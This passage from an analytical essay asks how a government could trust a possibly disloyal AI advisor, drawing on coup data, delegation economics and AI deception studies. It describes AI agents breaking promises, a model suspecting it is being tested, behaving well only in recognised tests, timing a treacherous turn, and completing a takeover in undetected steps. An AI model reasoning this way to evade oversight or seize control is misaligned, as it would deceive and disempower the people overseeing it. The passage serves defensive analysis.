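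Only 12 of the 21 games had deadlines, and those games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises in more ordinary situations. Groups of five AI agents played ten rounds of six well-known games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to promise to order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one. In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains by tricking the others into working harder.

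How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 percent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3 percent in Weakest Link. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 observations of Weakest Link. By the earlier calculation, a record like that would practically rule out a disloyal advisor that slips 2 percent of the time. Yet the same model broke its word 61.9 percent of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses.

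The calculation goes wrong here because it treats every observation as a sample of the same behavior. A hundred furniture purchases are evidence of how the advisor will handle the next one, but they are evidence of how it will handle the grid only if it faces similar temptations there. The ministers are worried about the grid because the temptations there are different.

The rate of broken promises also changed between rounds of the same game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcements every time in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6 percent of the time in the second. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 percent in the first round to at least 33 percent by the fifth. Where broken promises were most common, the agents had usually written in their private plans that they intended to break them. Shi and colleagues caution that the model also generated these plans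 as text, so they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Agents sometimes break their word in ways that help others. The Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if they had kept their word.

The models in both experiments were in a very different position from an advisor serving a government. Payne's models played enemies, and the other study instructed each agent to make the best strategic decision for itself. A model that bluffs a rival may still be honest with its principal. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. The studies also cover only a few games, and the developers of the leading models in them have since released newer models. The results are good evidence that a model's honesty can vary with the situation, but they are a poor basis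 for estimating how often a current model would betray the people it works for.

### When the advisor suspects a test

A government cannot watch an advisor make fifty real decisions about who controls the grid, but it or the developer can stage them with invented files and suppliers, and control software that is not connected to anything. An advisor that passes also has a record at high stakes. But a disloyal advisor that recognizes the staged cases will behave well in them and wait for a real one.

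At least one current model often suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

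Suppose, as a worst case, that a disloyal advisor recognizes 96 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, and slips 2 percent of the time in the rest. Its chance of slipping in each test is then 0.04 × 0.02, or 0.08 percent. A hundred passed tests would lower the probability of disloyalty from 5 percent to only 4.6 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if the advisor recognized none of them. The government would need about 2,500 tests to learn as much as from 100 that the advisor did not recognize.

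However, a model can often suspect a test without being able to tell tests from real work. A model that considers the possibility of a test in 96 percent of tests might do so just as often in its real work, and its good behavior in tests would then be a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere. The ministers need to know how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than during real work, which can't be worked out from the rate in tests alone.

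An advisor that can't tell a test from a real opportunity may also hold back for fear of a trap. Suppose that an advisor that betrays the government in a test gains nothing and forfeits a total of 30, while a real betrayal always succeeds and goes unpunished. It will pass up a gain of 20 if it thinks the chance of a test is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 30 equals 0.6 × 20. To pass up a gain of 1,000, it would have to be more than 97 percent sure that it was being tested. Hidden tests therefore discourage small betrayals much more effectively than very large ones. An advisor that expected further opportunities would be more careful, because it would lose those too if it were caught in a test.

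The government can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real past cases and mixing them into the advisor's ordinary work. This is fairly easy for a staged decision about office furniture but harder for one about the national grid, because an advisor with access to the news or the grid's own data can check whether the story is true. The ministers may therefore have convincing evidence of how the advisor behaves in small decisions and much weaker evidence for large ones.

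A record is also evidence mainly about the version of the model that produced it. Suppose the advisor makes 100 good recommendations over a year, and then its developer replaces it with a more capable version under the same name. The ministers would be wrong to carry over the full record, because the new version made none of those recommendations, may have different aims and may be better at recognizing tests. The old record still gives them some evidence about the developer's methods.

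## When a successful betrayal removes the power to punish it

Once an advisor has locked the ministers out of the power grid and the army's communications, nobody can confiscate its bond or stop its salary. The advisor loses the bond and salary only if the betrayal fails, so the deterrence condition has to change.

### The odds at which an attempt pays

Let p be the success probability, the chance that an attempted decisive defection succeeds. Honesty is still worth L. An advisor that makes the attempt ends up with G + L if it succeeds and with nothing if it fails, assuming for now that the government punishes every failure. The attempt is therefore worth p × (G + L), which is more than L if

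**p × G > (1 − p) × L.**

To deter a betrayal that has probability p of succeeding, the loss from failure must be at least p ÷ (1 − p) times the gain from success. That minimum is equal to the gain when the chance of success is 50 percent, 9 times the gain at 90 percent, and 99 times at 99 percent.

| Success probability (p) | Forfeit needed to deter a gain of 1,000 | Largest gain that the present forfeit of 30 deters |
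|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 31 | 970 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 0.3 |

If control of the state is worth 1,000 to the advisor and a failed attempt forfeits 30, the advisor breaks even when its chance of success, p, is 30 ÷ 1,030, or about 2.9 percent. An advisor with a 3 percent chance therefore has a reason to try. If control were worth only 20, it would need a 60 percent chance.

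The government may also leave some failed attempts unpunished. Suppose the ministers find a hidden access route in the grid software in time, and the advisor blames the supplier. If the government can prove betrayal in only three in ten such cases, the break-even chance falls from 2.9 to about 0.9 percent.

However, the ministers can strengthen deterrence more by lowering p than by raising q. Raising q from 0.8 to 1 added only a quarter to the expected loss, but lowering p from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the forfeit needed to deter betrayal from 9,000 to 111. That is still more than the 79 the advisor could lose by staking all its savings. A forfeit of 79 deters the advisor only if p is below about 7 percent.

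### What coups show about the odds

The nearest human equivalent to a decisive defection is a coup, because an officer who wins controls the courts and police that would have punished him had he lost. Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced a dataset of coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still update it. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting leader, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. From 1950 through 2023, the data include 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. The total has changed little since then, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), which relies on the same data, puts it at more than 490.

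The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* separately counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41 percent.

At even odds, a coup attempt is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least as much as everything the plotter could lose, which may include his life. Hundreds of officers have accepted roughly those odds, so the threat of severe punishment for failure did not deter them. Some may have overestimated their chances. In Venezuela, all 13 coup attempts after 1950 failed.

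Others may have had little left to lose. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from command. A threat deters people only if they can avoid punishment by behaving well. If the advisor in the running example thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the ministers will dismiss it and seize its bond whatever it does, honesty is worth 6 to it instead of 30. It then has a reason to attempt a takeover with a 0.6 percent chance of success.

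The success rate does not show how often the average general would succeed, since plotters tend to wait for good odds. Coup attempts are also rare, at about 4 per country per century. Most officers may be loyal, afraid of failure or short of opportunities, but the totals don't show which.

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups and finds that high-ranking officers were the largest group. Coups from the top of the hierarchy are also much more likely to succeed than those from the lower and middle ranks, so the people to whom a government gives the most power have the best chance of overthrowing it.

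President Salvador Allende of Chile made Augusto Pinochet commander-in-chief of the army on August 23, 1973, after General Carlos Prats resigned. Nineteen days later, the armed forces overthrew Allende. In that time, the appointment probably gave Pinochet little more to lose, but it gave him command of the army. A car bomb killed Prats and his wife in Buenos Aires in 1974. Pinochet ruled until 1990 and commanded the army until 1998. He later faced criminal charges but died in 2006 without a conviction. Even if he had been certain in 1973 that he would be punished 25 years later, a discount factor of 0.95 per year would have given that punishment only 28 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

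A coup leaves foreign governments intact, so they could in principle punish the winner, but they often don't. *Coup Contagion?*, by Ben Hammou and Powell in allAfrica, counts 11 successful and 5 failed coups in Africa from 2020 to December 2025. The African Union forbids coup leaders to stand for election, yet those in Chad and Gabon did so with almost no consequences. Foreign governments have a practical reason to be lenient, because whoever controls a country has things they want. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends isolating coup leaders while the coup might still be reversed, but once they have consolidated power, it advises American officials to negotiate with them and be prepared to make concessions.

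A plotter who seizes power may still face attempts to overthrow him. General Abdourahamane Tiani seized power in Niger in July 2023 and survived a coup attempt in August 2026. According to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*, the main threat to him now comes from his own military. This risk reduces G for any plotter who thinks ahead, but evidently not by enough to deter the officers who tried to overthrow Tiani.

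### When armed guardians stay loyal

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that a dangerous neighbor makes a coup more likely, because the ruler has to build a bigger army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this reasoning leaves out the fact that a general who overthrows the ruler then faces the same neighbor.

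In the model, the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1 and the army has a strength of S, which depends on the general's skill and the resources the ruler gives him. A coup succeeds with probability S ÷ (S + 1). The army then faces an outside threat of strength T and defeats it with probability S ÷ (S + T), whether the general has stayed loyal or taken over. Being ruler is worth 1 to the general, and staying loyal is worth a smaller amount, b. He gets nothing if the outside threat wins or his coup fails, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c.

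Loyalty is therefore worth b × S ÷ (S + T), and a coup is worth S ÷ (S + 1) × S ÷ (S + T) − c. In the next table, the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards, b is 0.25, and c is 0.3.

| Outside threat (T) | Chance that the army defeats it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general does better by taking over if the neighbor is weak and by staying loyal if the neighbor is strong. The threat from a strong neighbor makes both options worse, but it hurts a new ruler more than a loyal general because the ruler has more to lose.

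In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always choose an army that will stay loyal, although it may be weaker than the country's defense requires. Coups happen in the model only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably large builds a strong army, and if the general can see that the threat is small, he uses that army against her. McMahon and Slantchev point out that coups are less common during wars and international crises, when both the ruler and the general can see the danger. Other researchers explain this pattern differently, for example by arguing that an army lacks opportunities for a coup while it is fighting.

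The ministers in the running example may learn about cyberattacks on the grid mainly from the advisor. If they give it more control whenever it reports a greater danger, a disloyal advisor can increase its power by exaggerating. The ministers need an independent estimate of the threat before they hand over emergency powers.

An outside threat must also endanger the advisor to keep it loyal. A general who wins a coup and loses the war is finished, but a foreign attack on the power grid might not threaten an AI system with copies abroad. The nearest equivalent for an AI advisor may be its dependence on the people who repair and power its computers. If a takeover would leave nobody to do that work, the system has a reason to stay loyal until it no longer needs those people.

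The model also suggests that a ruler should hire the most competent general available and limit his resources, rather than hire a loyal fool who would waste them. By the same reasoning, a government would do better with a very capable AI advisor that has little access than with a poor one that has a lot. This depends on the government being able to control that access. In the model, a general cannot give himself more soldiers, but a very capable AI system might gain access to systems the government never opened to it.

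Armies can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators worry less that a competent army will stage a coup than that it won't save them from an uprising, since such armies often survive a change of regime. In his account, a competent army is loyal only when a movement threatens everyone in the elite. An advisor could likewise notice a foreign attack on the grid and keep quiet. The betrayal's chance of success would then depend on the attacker's skill, and the ministers would find it very hard to prove that the silence was deliberate.

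### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, a disloyal AI system cooperates while it is weak, because people can still shut it down or retrain it, and stops without warning once it is strong enough to prevent that.

In the running example, attempting a takeover with success probability p improves the system's position by 1,030p − 30 on average. Suppose p starts at zero and rises by two percentage points per period as the ministers give the system more access. An attempt first has a positive expected gain in the second period, when p reaches 4 percent. But at a discount factor of 0.95, the system does better by waiting until p reaches about 41 percent, which takes 21 periods. If p rises by five points per period, the system waits until it is almost certain to succeed.

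A system that expects its developer to replace it soon would not wait as long to defect, because a better chance may never come. Acting earlier would make it more likely to fail, and a failed attempt might warn people while they could still respond. Governments should not count on this warning, since a failed attempt may look like an ordinary malfunction.

People might try to agree on terms with the system before it becomes that strong. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about AI far more capable than people, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a young AI that promises to spend part of the universe's resources on human welfare if people let it grow. They expect it to break the promise because nobody could punish it by then, and because it probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake.

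They think people keep promises even when cheating would benefit them because of an accident of evolution. A good reputation was useful to our ancestors, but its benefits were distant, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a careful calculation of when cheating is safe. They see no reason to expect AI training to produce the same dislike. They also doubt that human honor is strong enough to rely on, given how many treaties European settlers broke once Native Americans could no longer resist.

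Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that badly wants a deal because a reckless rival is two months from building another system that would destroy both it and humanity. The AI might sincerely commit itself to sharing, but people could not tell a binding commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what it will want later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare accepting the deal to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. Dealers who can see that you know nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones.

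Verifying beforehand that the other side will cooperate would solve this problem in principle. Researchers wrote a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove, from the other's code, that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is quite different. Two superintelligent systems might do something similar, but nobody can read an AI system's learned parameters well enough to prove what it will do after it has become far more capable.

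Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to behave like honorable people. They doubt that this behavior would survive as the system grew, noting that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Their claim that nobody could enforce the deal follows from the condition above as p approaches 1. A reader can accept that claim without accepting their prediction that training will not produce lasting honesty in future systems.

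### A takeover in twenty steps

The calculations so far treat a takeover as a single act, but many takeovers would need a long series of steps. For example, the advisor might have to get its preferred supplier approved, have two inspectors transferred, and move the backup controls to the same network. If it needs twenty steps and each has a 10 percent chance of discovery, its chance of completing them all undetected is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

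A 12 percent chance of success is much better for the government than 90 percent, but it is still four times the break-even chance of 2.9 percent. To deter an advisor with a 12 percent chance of gaining 1,000, the government needs a forfeit of about 138. The present forfeit of 30 would deter the advisor only if the takeover took at least 34 such steps, or if each of the twenty steps had a 16 percent chance of discovery.

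An advisor that has begun also becomes harder to deter with each successful step. Its chance of completing the remaining steps is 35 percent after ten successes and 90 percent before the last step, so a threat that would have kept it from starting may not be enough to make it stop.

The 12 percent figure also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the ministry's inspectors are equally likely to be diligent, catching each step with a probability of 20 percent, or careless, catching nothing. The average chance of discovery per step is still 10 percent. But the advisor almost never gets past diligent inspectors and always gets past careless ones, so its chance of success is about 51 percent. An advisor that has worked in the ministry for years may know which kind the ministry has.

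Discovery must also stop the advisor from trying again. If the ministers cancel a suspicious contract but continue to trust the advisor, it can make another attempt. If each attempt has a 12 percent chance of success, five attempts give it a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The early steps are the easiest to excuse. For example, moving the backup controls to the same network could have been a reasonable way to save money.

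The argument that a betrayal takes too many steps to go unnoticed works if there is no shortcut, if different people check different steps, and if they treat one proven discovery as a reason to end the advisor's access. A betrayal may also take fewer steps as governments connect more of their systems. Someone who already has legitimate control of the grid, the payment system and the army's communications has few steps left to take.

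### An advisor that would settle for less

A risk-neutral advisor values a 3 percent chance of 1,000 the same as a certain 30. Most people would take the certain 30, at least if it were everything they owned. An advisor with modest aims might prefer a secure, comfortable position to a gamble on ruling the country.

Suppose the advisor's satisfaction with wealth x is x ÷ (x + 30), which rises with wealth but never reaches 1. Economists call this a bounded utility function. The advisor now has 30, so its satisfaction is 0.5. A successful takeover would raise its wealth to 1,030 and its satisfaction to 0.97, while failure would leave it with nothing. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth making only if p × 0.97 is more than 0.5. This requires a chance above 51 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for a risk-neutral advisor. Even a prize of a million would hardly lower the 51 percent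 threshold, because satisfaction can't go above 1.

At high odds the advisor still attempts the takeover, but the government can now deter it with a much smaller forfeit.

| Success probability (p) | Forfeit needed, risk-neutral advisor | Forfeit needed, bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 217 |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 1,284 |

A government could offer most of the 217 as future pay. With the bond at 11, it would need to raise the salary from 1 unit per period to about 11. That is expensive but possible, and nobody has to post the money in advance.

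The reward has to be secure. If the advisor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a new minister will dismiss it and take its bond however well it behaves, honest service is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It would then attempt a takeover if the chance of success were 21 percent, rather than waiting for 51 percent. A risk-averse advisor also wants to avoid the risk of dismissal, and a takeover may look like the safest way to do that.

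The advisor's specific aims also matter, even if they are modest. An advisor that wants only a small budget may be content once it has one, but one that wants to be as certain as possible of keeping that budget could have a reason to control anybody who might take it away. Developers would therefore need to know that a system is cautious about power itself, and would stay cautious even if seizing power no longer carried any risk. Coup plotters are weak evidence on this point, since people who dislike risk presumably don't often attempt coups.

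### Contracts and rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2024 paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AI systems legal rights, particularly the rights to make contracts and own property. It starts with a single encounter between humanity and a misaligned AI that is roughly as capable as people. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

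Both sides therefore attack, as in a single round of that game, and end up with 1,000. Each has a reason to act first, people by shutting the AI down and the AI by attacking them. A promise not to attack doesn't help, for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give.

Legal rights could change the payoffs. If an AI system could sell its work, keep the money and sue a customer who didn't pay, both sides would gain from trade, and an attack would end it. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. An AI that expects people to leave it alone now gets 6,000 from peace and only 5,000 from attacking, so it does better by keeping the peace, even if an attack would certainly succeed and nobody could punish it afterwards.

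Fear can still cause a war, because an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing otherwise. With these payoffs, it chooses peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 percent likely to do the same. The law would therefore have to make human promises to AI systems believable, but legislators can repeal a law that gives AI systems property rights as easily as they passed it.

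People must also have something to sell. At present an AI system depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and it would lose all of that by destroying them. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence that can produce these things itself and has better uses for the resources people consume. Trade might be worth far less than 5,000 to such a system, and the law would not change that. Rights and contracts are a more convincing safeguard while AI systems are capable but still dependent on people, and anyone who relies on this safeguard needs a plan for when the dependence ends.

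A deal is easier to enforce if the AI performs first. For example, the ministers could promise an AI advisor money for a cause of its choice if it reveals a hidden access route that it or an earlier version built. They can check that the route exists before they pay, so they don't need to predict what the advisor will want in ten years. The advisor has to trust the ministers instead, and they can earn that trust by paying promptly in small cases. This kind of deal appeals most to an advisor whose betrayal is unlikely to succeed. An advisor with a 90 percent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing 30 would want at least 897 to give up the plan.

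### An advisor with loyal aims

Someone confident of an advisor's loyalty could dismiss these calculations, because an advisor that wants what the principal wants gains nothing from a takeover, however likely it is to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev assume the opposite in their model, where every general would like to rule if he could do so safely. But many real generals have every opportunity for a coup and never attempt one, and it is hard to believe that the odds deterred them all.

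Loyal aims are the best outcome for an AI advisor, and developers are right to work toward them. But the ministers have to know that the developers have succeeded, and a good record may not be enough to show it. If there is a 5 percent chance that the advisor is disloyal and a 90 percent chance that a disloyal advisor would succeed, the risk of a takeover is 4.5 percent. To reduce that risk to 0.1 percent only by learning more about the advisor's aims, the ministers would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that it was loyal.

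An advisor might also act against the ministers out of a loyalty they would not recognize. In 2010, soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved the court that opposed him and called a referendum to stay in office for a third term. An advisor might likewise take control of the grid because it sincerely believes that the ministers are ruining the country. It might be right, but if it were wrong, the ministers and the public could not reverse the decision. An advisor acting on conviction is also unlikely to be thinking about its bond.

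The ministers can get the same reduction in risk without determining whether the advisor is loyal. If they lower a disloyal advisor's chance of success from 90 to 2 percent, the risk of a takeover falls from 4.5 to 0.1 percent, even if the advisor cares nothing for its bond or salary. If it does care about them, the present forfeit of 30 is enough to deter it, because 2 percent is below the break-even chance.

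## Limiting how much one advisor can decide

To deter a defection worth 1,000 to the advisor, the government in the running example would need a total forfeit above 1,250, which no official could pay and an AI system might not value. The ministers could instead satisfy G < q × L by reducing the gain, which depends largely on what they entrust to the advisor.

### A cap that keeps betrayal unprofitable

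Suppose the advisor can steal everything the ministers entrust to it and nothing else, so that G equals the value entrusted. With q at 0.8 and a forfeit of 30, the advisor expects to lose by betraying them as long as less than 24 units are exposed. That limit applies to the total the advisor can take before anybody notices. If the auditors need ten periods to discover a diversion, the advisor can repeat it ten times, so the cap is 2.4 units per period.

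Copies of an AI advisor that might act together have to share this amount. If eight ministries each use a copy and a single forfeit of 30 covers them all, each copy can control only 0.3 per period. In general,

**cap per copy per period = q × L ÷ (periods until detection × number of copies).**

| Situation | q × L | Periods until detection | Copies | Cap per copy per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
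| Original example | 24 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Faster audits | 24 | 5 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Betrayal hard to prove (q = 0.3) | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Eight copies | 24 | 10 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Eight copies, betrayal hard to prove | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |

Halving the time until detection doubles the cap, and so does doubling the forfeit. Faster audits are therefore often the cheapest way to let an honest advisor decide more.

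The value entrusted is only a rough substitute for G. An advisor who steers a contract usually gets a bribe worth only part of the contract's value. If no supplier would pay more than a tenth of that value, the ministers could entrust the advisor with contracts worth up to 240. But the gain can also be much larger than the contract's price. A maintenance contract for the grid's control software might cost 2 and give the supplier access worth 1,000. The ministers therefore need to limit which systems a recommendation can affect, as well as how much money it can move.

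### A cap based on what the government can survive

This deterrence cap is only as reliable as the estimates of q and L. If an advisor cares nothing about its bond or its position, L is zero and so is the cap. The ministers can instead assume the worst about the advisor and set the cap at the most they could lose and still govern. This survival cap requires an estimate of the possible harm, but not of the advisor's motives.

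Bank regulators use a cap of this kind. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, an international banking standard, limits how much a bank can lose if a single borrower or trading partner suddenly fails. Banks already have to hold more capital against riskier loans, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) explains that those rules implicitly assume infinitely many tiny loans, so that no single default matters. According to BIS's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures*, the general limit for one borrower or trading partner is 25 percent of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. A bank that had lent the maximum to each of three borrowers could lose all of those loans and still have a quarter of that capital left.

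The limit counts borrowers as one if they depend on each other and are likely to fail together. A government should likewise count copies of one AI model as one advisor, and probably different models from one developer too.

Suppose the government could lose 200 and still pay pensions and keep essential services running. The next table compares this survival cap with the deterrence cap of 24 for four decisions. Each figure covers everything the advisor could do before being detected.

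| Decision | Advisor's largest gain | Government's largest loss | Within deterrence cap (gain below 24)? | Within survival cap (loss up to 200)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office furniture | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Road-building program | 100 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Grid software from a supplier offering a bribe | 5 | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| Control of the reserves | 1,000 | 1,000 | No | No |

The caps conflict when the advisor's gain is very different from the government's loss, or when the government can absorb much more than the advisor can forfeit. With the road program, the ministers risk a painful but recoverable theft. They might accept that risk, although splitting the program until it fits within both caps would be safer. With the grid software, the bribe is too small to tempt an advisor that values its position, but the government's survival would depend on that assumption.

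For a decisive decision, the ministers should use only the survival cap. The deterrence cap depends on the probability of punishment, which means little once the advisor has disabled the courts and the police. Since no government can absorb the loss of its power to govern, the survival cap for such decisions is zero. The advisor can still recommend who should run the grid, but its recommendation alone must not decide the matter.

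### What expertise a narrower range loses

Every cap also prevents an honest advisor from making some good decisions. Economists study this tradeoff as optimal delegation. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), a principal faces an advisor who knows more but has different preferences. The principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what the advisor does, but can commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the advisor picks the one it likes best.

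*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with introducing the problem in 1977. He proved that, in the simplest case, the principal should permit a continuous range of decisions. Suppose the right budget for grid repairs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The advisor knows the right figure, the ministers don't, and the advisor always wants to spend 10 more than that. The government's loss is the square of the error, so a budget that is off by 10 means a loss of 100 and one off by 20 means a loss of 400.

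An advisor with complete freedom overspends by 10 every time, for a loss of 100. If the ministers ignored the advisor and always spent 50, their average loss would be 833. They do best by letting the advisor choose any budget up to 90. This cap matters only when the right budget is above 80, because only then would the advisor want to spend more than 90. In those cases the right budget is 90 on average, so the ministers could not improve on 90 without knowing more. By the same reasoning, the best cap in general is 100 minus the advisor's bias.

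| Permitted budgets | Average loss, bias of 10 | Average loss, bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100 | 900 |
| Up to 90 | 87 | 633 |
| Up to 70 | 153 | 540 |
| Up to 50 | 460 | 687 |
| Always 50, whatever the advice | 833 | 833 |

If the advisor is only slightly biased, the best cap is only slightly better than no cap, and a cap of 50 loses half the benefit of the advisor's knowledge. With a bias of 30, having no cap is worse than ignoring the advisor, but the advice is still worth having with a cap of 70. Once the bias reaches 50, the ministers do at least as well by setting the budget themselves.

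A narrow range can also make the advisor less informed. In Ball and Gao's model, the advisor must do research to learn the right decision, and has little reason to do it if it has little control over the result. The best set of permitted decisions can therefore have a gap around the choice the advisor would make without research. In the example, an uninformed advisor with a bias of 10 would choose 60, so the ministers might forbid budgets close to 60. This matters most for human advisors, because research takes effort they would rather avoid.

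The ministers could go further and permit only a few separate options. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that a choice between two points can be better than a range if the advisor's bias varies strongly with circumstances. *Random Cap* (2026) gives an example in which only two decisions can be right. In the units used here, these are budgets of 40 and 90, which are equally likely, and the advisor again wants to spend 10 too much. If the ministers permit only those two budgets, the advisor picks the right one every time. If they only set a cap of 90, it spends 50 when 40 would be right, and the average loss is 50.

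But this precision depends on knowing the bias. If the advisor wants to spend 30 too much, it wants to spend 70 when the right budget is 40. Given a choice between 40 and 90, it takes 90, which is closer. The average loss is then 1,250, compared with 450 under the simple cap. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) find in *Robust Delegation* that a range is always the best protection against the worst case if the principal is unsure of the advisor's preferences and the decision lies on a single scale. In slides on the same work, Alonso and colleagues explain that sophisticated rules leave more room for manipulation. A government that doesn't know its advisor's aims should therefore prefer a simple cap to a more sophisticated menu of options.

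These models are about advisors who want somewhat too much. A disloyal advisor may want an outcome that the ministers would never choose, and the damage could be far greater than the square of a budgeting error. Suppose that a budget above 70 would let a disloyal advisor do damage worth 10,000, and that 5 percent of advisors are disloyal. Lowering the cap from 90 to 70 increases the average loss from a slightly biased advisor by a little under 70, but removes an expected loss of up to 500. The tighter cap is worthwhile, even though it is too strict under the standard theory.

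### Who decides when the ministers always agree

An advisor who can't sign anything can still make most of the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule an advisor. But a principal who knows much less than the advisor, and whose interests are not too different, does better by approving the advisor's proposal than by guessing at an alternative.

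In the model, the principal and the advisor separately investigate a set of possible projects. If the principal learns which project serves it best, it chooses that one. If only the advisor learns anything, it proposes its own favorite and the principal approves it. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

Suppose busy ministers learn enough to judge for themselves 10 percent of the time, while their advisor does so 90 percent of the time. The ministers then make their own choice in 10 percent of cases and approve the advisor's choice in 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). The advisor therefore chooses about eight out of nine projects that go ahead, even though it has no formal authority.

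The ministers in this example are behaving sensibly. If their own favorite project is worth 100 to them and the advisor's is worth 60 on average, approving a recommendation they cannot check is better than doing nothing. But if the advisor could be disloyal and the decision concerns the grid, a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000 gives approval an expected loss of 500, far more than the 60 they hope to gain. They should then refuse to act on a recommendation they cannot check, however good it looks.

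The cap therefore has to cover everything the ministers may do on the advisor's word alone, as well as the advisor's own powers. If the survival cap is 200, a minister can't sign a contract worth 300 after reading only the advisor's summary. Above the cap, the ministers need grounds for the decision that do not come from the advisor, such as a second approval from someone who has examined the evidence independently.

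Real authority also grows without anyone deciding to extend it. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, superiors learn less about each proposal when they have more subordinates to supervise, and they check urgent decisions less carefully. Bonuses for good results have a similar effect, because a superior who expects better proposals has less reason to investigate them. A government that links its advisor's pay to results might therefore strengthen the advisor's incentives but weaken its own checks.

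Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. A low count doesn't prove that the subordinates are deciding, because they may not propose what they expect their superiors to reject. Still, if the ministers have approved all of the last 300 recommendations, they should assume that the advisor is making those decisions and apply the cap to them.

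The same problem arises in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

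The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and lenders decided whom to refuse, so SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority. However, the regulation protects individuals, so a government would have to write its own rule to stop a cabinet from choosing a grid operator on an AI system's advice.

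### How caps wear away

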